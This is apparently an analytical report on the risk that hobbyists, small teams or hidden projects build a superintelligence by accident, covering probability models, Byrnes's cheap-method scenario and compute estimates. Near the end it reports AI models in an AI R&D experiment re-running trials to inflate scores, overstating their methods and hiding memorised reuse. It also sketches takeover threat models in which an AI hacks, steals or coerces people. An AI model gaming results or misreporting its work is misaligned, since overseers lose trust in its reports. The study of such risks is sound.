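# Accidental superintelligence from unofficial developers, and whether sandboxing or a slowdown can reduce the risk

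## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Most writing about its dangers concerns a handful of large laboratories, because they are openly trying to build it. *The Problem*, an introduction from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Less has been written about hobbyists, academic groups, small companies, quiet commercial projects and hidden state projects, which work outside the group of laboratories that publish safety commitments and that regulators watch. Some people fear that one of these unofficial developers will produce a superintelligence without planning to, or without seeing the danger. They have proposed building and testing AI only in sealed environments, limiting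 computing power, and negotiating a slowdown between states.

The fear of accidental superintelligence predates current AI technology. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the event that sets off superhuman intelligence to surprise perhaps even the researchers who cause it. He gave a version of the essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human at every kind of task) before anyone can build safe AGI.

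### The argument in steps

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Many parties could build it.
3. Some of them will take no precautions.
4. One failure may be enough for a catastrophe.
5. So the care of the leading laboratories does not settle the matter.

The conclusion falls short of a prediction of catastrophe. It also holds whether or not the leading laboratories are careful, which is open to dispute. If they are careless too, there are more parties that might fail.

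According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), whether superintelligence is possible with current techniques depends on whether capability keeps rising with computing power and data, and whether any barrier stops the current approach short of the threshold. Vinge acknowledged that superintelligence might never happen. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of 1992 would have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

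Bergal gives three conditions under which many parties could build unsafe AGI. The first is that safe AGI is much harder to make than unsafe AGI. The second is that progress depends more on software than on hardware, or that the amount of hardware available to an individual grows quickly. The third is that organisations cannot keep their software secret for long, so nobody holds a large lead. In 2020, Bergal saw that small teams were close behind large ones and were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources.

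One commenter under Bergal's post thought the whole class of scenarios unlikely, because a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will. After that, the commenter expected things to get much better or much worse very fast. The commenter thought this argument might not hold if hardware was already plentiful when the method became known, or if a ban worked for a while. The second exception is a problem for anyone who favours a ban, since chips and know-how can keep spreading while the ban holds, leaving more people able to build AGI when it fails.

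Two thought experiments in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) support the claim that one failure may be enough. In the first, five semi-skilled people can make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorists become more dangerous, but most cities probably survive. In the second, the same five people can use the year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release. Both weapons are equally hard to make, but Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years in the second world because a single group has to succeed only once.

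Another commenter on Bergal's post leaned towards the view that superintelligence is more like the bomb than the germ. The commenter imagined one giant system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker ones that cost $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones that cost $10,000 each. At any moment the many weaker systems together outmatch the few best, so no newcomer can overpower the rest. This picture fails if copies of the best system are cheap to run, as the commenter conceded, or if the systems side with one another against people, as someone else in the discussion expected. Bergal also raised the possibility that safe AGI comes first but cannot defend the world against the unsafe AGI that follows. The argument for worrying about unofficial developers is strongest if attack is easier than defence, but nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether it is.

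### Computing terms

The number of groups that could build a superintelligence depends heavily on how much computing it takes. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, which is expensive. Inference is running the finished model. A group that could never afford to train a model may easily afford to run one if it gets a copy.

Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ of them per second, or nearly 10²⁰ in a day at full speed. Since chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A cluster that does the work of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, whoever made the chips.

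"Sandbox" has two unrelated meanings. In engineering, it is a computing environment, sealed off from outside systems, where people build or test an AI. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement for trying out products under a regulator's supervision. Only the engineering meaning is relevant to containing a superintelligence.

### What "accidental" can mean

Someone may build a superintelligence without intending to. Vinge imagined such a person excusing themselves by saying that all the previous models were catatonic and the team was only tweaking some parameters.

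A builder may also intend to make something powerful without expecting it to be dangerous. Bostrom describes a similar case, the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, assuming that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Both contributed, the yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a fishing boat.

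A superintelligence could also emerge from many interacting systems, without anyone building it as a single system. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though no company had designed its algorithms to crash the market. Vinge thought that if networks spread widely enough, it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly woken up.

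The flash crash example comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies society-wide harms from AI by whether a unified group is accountable for the technology and what that group expected or intended. If no such group is accountable, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility". If a group is accountable but did not expect a major impact, the result is "bigger than expected", as with a laboratory leak or a research prototype that someone repurposes. If the group expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the result is "worse than expected". The remaining categories cover people who foresee the harm and carry on, and people who intend it.

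The distinctions matter because each kind of accident falls outside a different rule. A duty to register superintelligence projects affects only people who know they are running one. Safety tests can reveal a danger the builder didn't expect, if they are good and mandatory. Neither rule works when the danger comes from interactions between many companies' systems, because there is no single project to register or test.

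Researchers also disagree about whether "accident" is the right word. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) complained that it makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable and lets negligent developers off. Krueger thinks most of the risk is "structural", like climate change, because it comes from incentives that push everyone towards less caution. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, who has also written a scenario about a small team with a far cheaper way to build AI, pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted a word for the case where an AGI kills everyone and the people who switched it on did not want that. Krueger objected that Byrnes was still assuming a single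 piece of code that somebody switches on.

Shah and Byrnes seem right about ordinary usage, in which "accidental" can mean unintended without settling whether anyone is to blame. But Krueger's last objection holds, so the case with no single system should be kept separate from the others.

Bostrom uses "inadvertent" more strictly, for disasters caused by bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the resulting disaster, but an enforceable agreement to wait could have prevented it. If instead all the parties misjudged the danger and would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, an agreement helps only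 if something else has already made them doubt their judgment.

### Vinge on prohibition

Vinge held out no hope for laws. Every advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Governments in deadly fear of the outcome would not stop progress either. (Vinge thought no better of confinement, and called it intrinsically impractical.)

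The argument is that somebody will always want the next advance, and no ban will stop everyone who wants it. A ban would therefore change only who makes the advance first, probably for the worse, because law-abiding developers would drop out.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against the idea that demand is irresistible. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, despite having no explicit agreement to hold back and although a country that went ahead might gain an edge. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) likewise finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought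 them inevitable. States may even hold back out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rivals and finds conditions under which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, although it would probably win. Under other conditions, a race is the only stable outcome.

Grace adds that if a superintelligence would ruin whoever made it, no deep economic force favours making one. People might still make one by mistake, because a builder who does not know what the project will become has no reason to hold back. This exception matters little in most debates about AI policy, but it is the subject of this report.

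The historical cases also do not show that restraint can hold everywhere, though they do show that it can hold widely and for decades, which is more than Vinge allowed. Grace mentions that someone in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it. The norm against editing embryos survived, and the harm stayed small. But if one failure with superintelligence is enough to cause disaster, a norm with the same record would not prevent it.

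A ban can still be useful even if some developers evade it. Grace describes a habit among people who worry about AI of treating any pressure as infinitely strong, so that they consider a regulation worthless if it misses one dangerous project. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology is eventually developed, the order still matters, and a delay can let protective technologies arrive first. Vinge partly agreed, granting that people are free to set the initial conditions. The remaining question about the 1993 claim is how long a given ban would delay the least scrupulous developer.

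### Many builders, one failure

Suppose that *n* builders each have the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, and that what happens to one has no bearing on what happens to the others. Each avoids disaster with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the discussion of Bergal's post, Shah guessed that a party able to build an unaligned AGI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) would, on average, build it with probability 0.01. One such system would then be expected once about 100 parties had the ability. If building it amounts to disaster, the formula puts the chance of disaster with 100 such parties at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

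| Chance of disaster per builder | 10 builders | 100 builders | 1,000 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Greater care by the leading developers alone might do little to reduce the overall risk. If ten of Shah's hundred builders become perfectly safe, the chance of disaster falls only from 63% to 60%. Halving the risk at all hundred lowers the chance to 39%. For a given average risk, the chance of at least one disaster is lowest when all builders are equally risky. If one builder is certain to cause a disaster and the other 99 never will, the average risk is still 1%, but disaster is certain.

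Nobody has data on *p*. Shah argued for a low figure, citing laws, natural human caution, and widespread knowledge of the risk, perhaps after a smaller incident served as a warning. Another participant had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies". The participant admitted they were probably not representative, but doubted that only one party in a hundred would go ahead.

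It is also unclear what *n* should count. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophic risks from AI are ongoing, because a misuse that people prevent for years can still happen later, when the systems, institutions or actors change. On that view, each builder faces the risk repeatedly, and *n* should count those occasions instead of builders.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the builders' risks are independent. Builders read the same papers, start from the same published models, hear the same warnings and live under some of the same laws. If all hundred succeeded or failed together, the chance of disaster would stay at 1%. Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a frightening incident and strict laws hold each builder's risk to 0.1%, and a 10% chance that nothing of the kind happens and each runs a risk of 9.1%. Each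 builder's average risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 19%, less than a third of Shah's implied 63%.

Language models built with similar methods can make strongly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of one model into a simulated market for forecasts. Their errors correlated at 0.68, so the ten carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market did slightly worse than a single copy (67.6% correct against 70.2%). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. These forecasting errors by large companies' models provide little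 direct evidence about whether two unofficial developers would lose control of an AI, but they make it hard to assume that different teams' failures would be independent.

Dependence between projects lowers the chance of at least one disaster only if the average risk stays the same, and a flaw in a method that everyone copies raises the risk for everyone at once. Good methods can also spread through copying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state finds ways to handle the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and shares them, other states are likely to adopt them. A hidden project may be the last to hear of such a method, but it could use a published one as easily as anyone.

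### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that someone may go ahead with something most of their peers think too dangerous, even without greed or rivalry. Suppose several parties can each take some step alone, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step happens if even one party acts, so the most optimistic party decides for everyone. As the number of parties grows, so does the chance that at least one makes an error large enough for a bad idea to look good.

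In their model, the true value of the step is *V*, each party's estimate is *V* plus an independent error, and *F* gives the probability that the error falls below a given size. When *V* is negative, a single party wrongly acts with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *n* parties acts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one party alone wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50% with four parties and 97% with twenty.

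Their clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The model may understate the risk for superintelligence, since it assumes that errors of optimism and pessimism are equally common among those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues note, in discussing who should get a vote on such a step, that people who think an initiative is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out. Those able to act would then be disproportionately optimists. Shared information lowers the risk, because parties who see the same evidence make fewer independent errors.

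Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can pool what they know before anyone acts. Each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting, because being the only one willing to act is evidence of a mistake. In one version of the model, two parties should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. Or each can defer to the group, through a vote or existing law, whatever they privately believe. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year.

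One objection is that much progress, and some useful leaks, came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that strong habits of deference in the past may have offset the curse. The reply is reasonable, but it does not establish how much deference is right in any given field.

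Any of these remedies would be hard to apply to unofficial developers. The microbiologists knew who their colleagues were, but a hidden project cannot join a vote, and a team that does not think it is building a superintelligence will not realise that it has a decision to share. National law helps within a country, but the same problem then arises between countries, because the state with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to permit it. A treaty that every signatory must ratify before it takes effect has the reverse problem, because the signatory with the lowest opinion of it can block it for all the others.

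## A small team that finds a far cheaper way to build AI

An unofficial developer could take everyone by surprise if superintelligence turned out to need little computing and little work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the fullest recent case that it will. Byrnes trained as a physicist and researches AI safety, focusing on the brain's algorithms. He expects someone to discover a new kind of AI, probably within 5 to 25 years, that learns somewhat as the brain does and needs a tiny fraction of the computing that language models use. He thinks a small group could then go from an obscure research project to a superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in a week. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead assume that language models will improve smoothly until they become superintelligent.

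Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, popularised an older version of the scenario under the name "foom". In it, a small team's AI improves its own design, which makes it better at finding the next improvement, and so on. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique, describes the result as a leap from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation in hours or days.

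Byrnes thinks the leap can happen without the loop. He borrows a rough formula from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Yudkowsky expected rapid growth because effort would surge once AIs did the research. Byrnes expects it because of low recalcitrance, since he thinks the right method will be easy to improve once somebody has it. He also thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be good enough at everything else to be dangerous. Watching for AIs that redesign themselves might therefore give a regulator early warning of Yudkowsky's scenario but no warning of Byrnes's.

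### The brain as evidence for a better method

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to physics. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet the same human brain invented farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and language models lack.

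The first part of this argument is sound, since brains exist and so some physical process can do what brains do. But that doesn't show that language models can't do the same things another way, or that the brain's method is simple enough for a small team to work out. One commenter on the essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several rival designs match the transformer, the design behind most language models, but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that the missing ingredient is elsewhere. In that case, the first AGI might be a language model with extra parts, and the companies with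 the best language models would have a head start.

Byrnes doesn't defend his claim that language models will stall, saying only that people will find out soon. He thinks the important ability is working out how to do something unfamiliar, as distinct from already knowing how. A little evidence on this now comes from a test that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AIs played a complex board game repeatedly and struggled to learn from experience. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three newer models later improved substantially over ten games on the same test. One board game can't settle the question, but the change came quickly and counts against Byrnes's claim.

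### One gaming chip

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch. Most of his reasoning is in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mainly about running such an AI rather than training it. The essay starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. Byrnes counts each signal as one floating-point operation (FLOP), which puts the brain at no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

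He considers even this too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not have to imitate its neurons, just as multiplying two numbers doesn't require the very slow process of simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He thinks skipping the imitation might reduce the computation needed by another factor of 100, but says he offers no justification for that figure. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming that researchers had had about three years to make the method efficient.

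The synapse count is a rough measurement, but the rest of the estimate depends on choices. Joe Carlsmith's report, which Byrnes used as his starting point, allowed up to 10¹⁵ events per second and up to 100 FLOP for each. That gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, though for an AI that had to pass an easier test. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said he would not be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were enough.

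Memory is another difficulty. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the gaming chip he had in mind, with its assumed 16 gigabytes of memory. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after someone reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the chip's memory, but he kept his headline probabilities. The researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training would take about 1,000 chips because of memory requirements, not speed.

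Byrnes estimates the computation needed to train an AI from the computation needed to run one, using a person as a comparison. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky had put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap except that the algorithms are different.

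In the 2025 essay, Byrnes expects the new method to need less than a thousandth of the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thousandth would be 2 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for that at the speed given above, so training on a single gaming chip would be practical only if the method needed even less computing. Ten H100s at full speed would need about three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s or something similar, which he calls inexpensive, widely available and almost impossible to track.

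Byrnes's conclusion doesn't depend on his estimate being exact. A commenter put the computing in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and its cost at roughly $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years. A small company could afford that. But if Byrnes's estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000, the project would again need a large data centre.

### Thirty person-years

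In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the new method's first impressive result to a superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

He explains the difference by how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model learns mainly by imitating human text, so it quickly becomes useful but has trouble going beyond what people already know. The new kind of AI would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as children without a language did when they invented Nicaraguan Sign Language. It would look useless for a long time. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming useful, so most of the hard work would be over by the time anyone was impressed. His example is AlphaZero, a program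 that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Developers could also improve the new AI by adding neurons, running it faster and making copies that share what they learn.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the comments. Greenblatt expects the first version of a brain-like method to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, because new technologies usually work badly at first, so it would first succeed on a huge cluster. Somebody with far more chips would then have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Greenblatt also thinks that language models have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, even though they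 took years of work.

Greenblatt also disputes the board-game example. Chess and Go programs spent many years at levels between weak and strong human players. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. A team that reached the skilled level with ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them, too many to fit in a basement.

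Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which must be useful. If the brain relies on, say, 20 separate innovations, a team that has found some of them should have a working but weaker AI, and might need years to find the rest. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a finished one part by part may find that nothing moves until the last part is in place. Byrnes similarly replied that a partial copy of the brain might do nothing that language models can't already do, and so would impress nobody.

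The steam engine shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is likely. Byrnes offers his number of person-years as a guess, and no experiment bears directly on it. The closest precedents, Go programs and language models, both improved over years. In July 2026 Byrnes added that language models' long run of efficiency gains came from their dependence on data and computing, and so would not apply to a brain-like AI. Even so, the sudden jump seems to be the weakest step in his argument, and the absence of warning depends on it.

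Greenblatt put the chance of a small-team leap at about 3%, or slightly higher out of deference to people who disagree. His estimate covers only a team with less computing power than 32 H100s that goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. This must happen before any larger group has built powerful AI and while no agreement is holding the larger groups back. The 3% therefore doesn't cover all of Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. It also excludes the case in which governments restrain the large laboratories and a small team carries on.

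### How an accident could come without warning

If the gap really is that short, the method would be slow, obscure and worse than a chatbot at nearly everything until two years or less before superintelligence. Byrnes compares the method at that stage to probabilistic programming, a research field with a few niche uses and some enthusiasts that most people ignore. A single training run might then produce both the first impressive result and superintelligence within the same week.

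The usual signs of a dangerous project would be missing. A team that needs only a few chips has no reason to raise billions of dollars or rush out a product. Its engineers would gain more by improving the model than by preparing it for customers. Byrnes therefore expects the team to release nothing before superintelligence, so the public would never see a weaker version misbehave. Perhaps even the team would not have used the model much, since it might still be exploring what it had made.

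The builders could easily misjudge the danger. They would most recently have seen a system that couldn't do much. Tests would be a poor guide, because this kind of AI keeps learning after training and could later work out something it didn't understand when tested. Byrnes says that nearly everyone he can think of who is looking for a successor to language models presents the work as good for safety, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He considers most of them sincere but mistaken. They are the selected optimists that Bostrom and colleagues warned about, and they wouldn't think of themselves as taking a risk on everyone's behalf.

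Caution could slow the last stage only if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and used its lead for testing. Byrnes thinks this might add months. If others learned the method, he expects that tens of thousands of parties could train a superintelligence from scratch, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to restrict publication of the research leading to it. If 10,000 builders each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

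One commenter asked whether the project's use of resources would expose it. Byrnes had described an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once, and the commenter thought somebody would surely notice the hiring. The commenter also doubted that the AI could learn enough in secret. AlphaZero needed only the rules of a game, but an AI that studies the real world has to collect data, run experiments and wait for results.

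Anyone who noticed the hiring would probably do so too late to prevent the accident, because the AI would already have to be superhuman to run such an enterprise. The doubt about learning is more serious, because a basement project would be slower and easier to see if training itself required spending a lot of time and resources on contact with the world. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence needn't know much at first if it can learn fast, for instance by spending a day reading about cryptocurrency. That answer works for subjects people have written about but is weaker for new science, where an experiment may take months however fast the AI thinks.

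The same disagreement affects estimates of how much damage one accident could do. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence could overpower everything that came before it, including any number of human-level AIs, because it would find so many opportunities that they had missed. It could hack computers, earn or steal money, and hire, trick or threaten people into doing physical work. If so, superintelligence is more like Bostrom's germ than his bomb. Byrnes and a commenter disagreed, without much evidence on either side, about whether it could even outlast the collapse of civilisation. Byrnes thinks it could, since one solar-powered chip and one robot able to build others might be enough to start again. The commenter objected that such chips and robots would fail within weeks or months without the industries that supply them, so an AI that wrecked civilisation would also destroy itself.

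### Who would find the method first

Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found a cheap and powerful method. He concedes that few very profitable inventions have gone undiscovered for years after they became possible, but he lists some that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. To the suggestion that billions of dollars from companies would have solved it, he answered perhaps, but not necessarily. He added that a difficult problem need not have a complicated proof, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

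On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable.

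Byrnes's historical point still holds, because the hypothesis was provable all along and 167 years of effort by very able people had not been enough to prove it. But the proof doesn't support his hope of elegance, at least until someone finds a shorter proof. If the missing learning method is anything like it, the discovery may go to whoever can search the most possibilities, which would put a small team with one good idea at a disadvantage.

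The proof counts more heavily against Byrnes's reply about AI-led discovery. Some people expect AI agents, probably at a large laboratory, to discover whatever comes after language models. Byrnes answered that language models would help only as other research tools do, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. That comparison no longer holds in mathematics, where Claude has done things a search engine does not. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic reported that in an earlier attempt Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had found a new result and offered to write it up. Still, the successful search depended on an expert, Alpöge, to choose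 its direction.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI's success in mathematics to carry over to AI research, perhaps more strongly. Mathematicians want understanding as well as answers, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel recounts an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that the transformer, invented in 2017, could have been invented two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognised the value of one of its main ingredients. An AI that tirelessly combines known ideas might have found it sooner. The example also gives Byrnes's view a little support, since it means that a very valuable method was within reach for two years before anyone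 found it.

A direct test gave a less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI published in October. The researchers chose a training method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two leading models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would perform as well. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to develop ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

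Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the starting point, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye credited it with 15% after correcting for that. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, despite indicating in their notes that this would inflate the results. Their write-ups made the methods look newer and more useful than they were.

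Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and stopped after several bad results. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with it. This matters for a small team that hopes to use AI agents in place of experienced engineers.

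The experiment supports Byrnes on a narrow point, that in mid-2026 AI could not reliably invent even a modest improvement to language model training. Inventing a replacement for language models would presumably be harder. But the experiment compared the models with only one paper, and Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

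The companies' reports on their own research fit both results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which doesn't include the kind of discovery Byrnes has in mind. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference. Some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of computing a day on such agents. If agents used on that scale can find a new learning method, a large laboratory will probably get there first. If the method takes an insight that agents can't yet supply, a university group or a start-up has a better chance, and the search may last many years.

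Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure he cares whether language models make the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But the question matters a good deal for the risk from unofficial developers. A large laboratory that found the method first might recognise the danger. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will need huge clusters, the laboratory would have more than a year before a small team could follow. If Byrnes is right about how much computing is needed, its lead would last only until the idea leaked.

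## What small and scattered clusters can train

Byrnes's scenario depends on a discovery that nobody has made. With present methods, an unofficial developer would have to train a language model, and the leading ones take far more computing than a small group can buy. That gap may shrink as methods improve. A group without a large cluster may also be able to borrow chips from many people over the internet.

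### Sixteen chips

Suppose a small project owns sixteen H100s. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that these manage 40% of their full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A year is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster's output in a year is

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is ten times as much as Byrnes expects his undiscovered method to need. But it is only a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a five-thousandth of 10²⁷ FLOP, a round figure for a frontier run (one of the largest that the leading companies carry out). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices a pair of such clusters at $1.6 million with servers and networking, so one costs about $800,000. A start-up or a university department could pay that, though few hobbyists could. (Sixteen is also the largest number of H100s that one draft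 treaty would leave unregistered.)

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, which is what people mean by algorithmic progress. If the computing needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10²⁷ ÷ *gᵗ*. The sixteen chips can train it in a year once *gᵗ* reaches 5,000, so the wait is

*t* = ln(5,000) ÷ ln(*g*)

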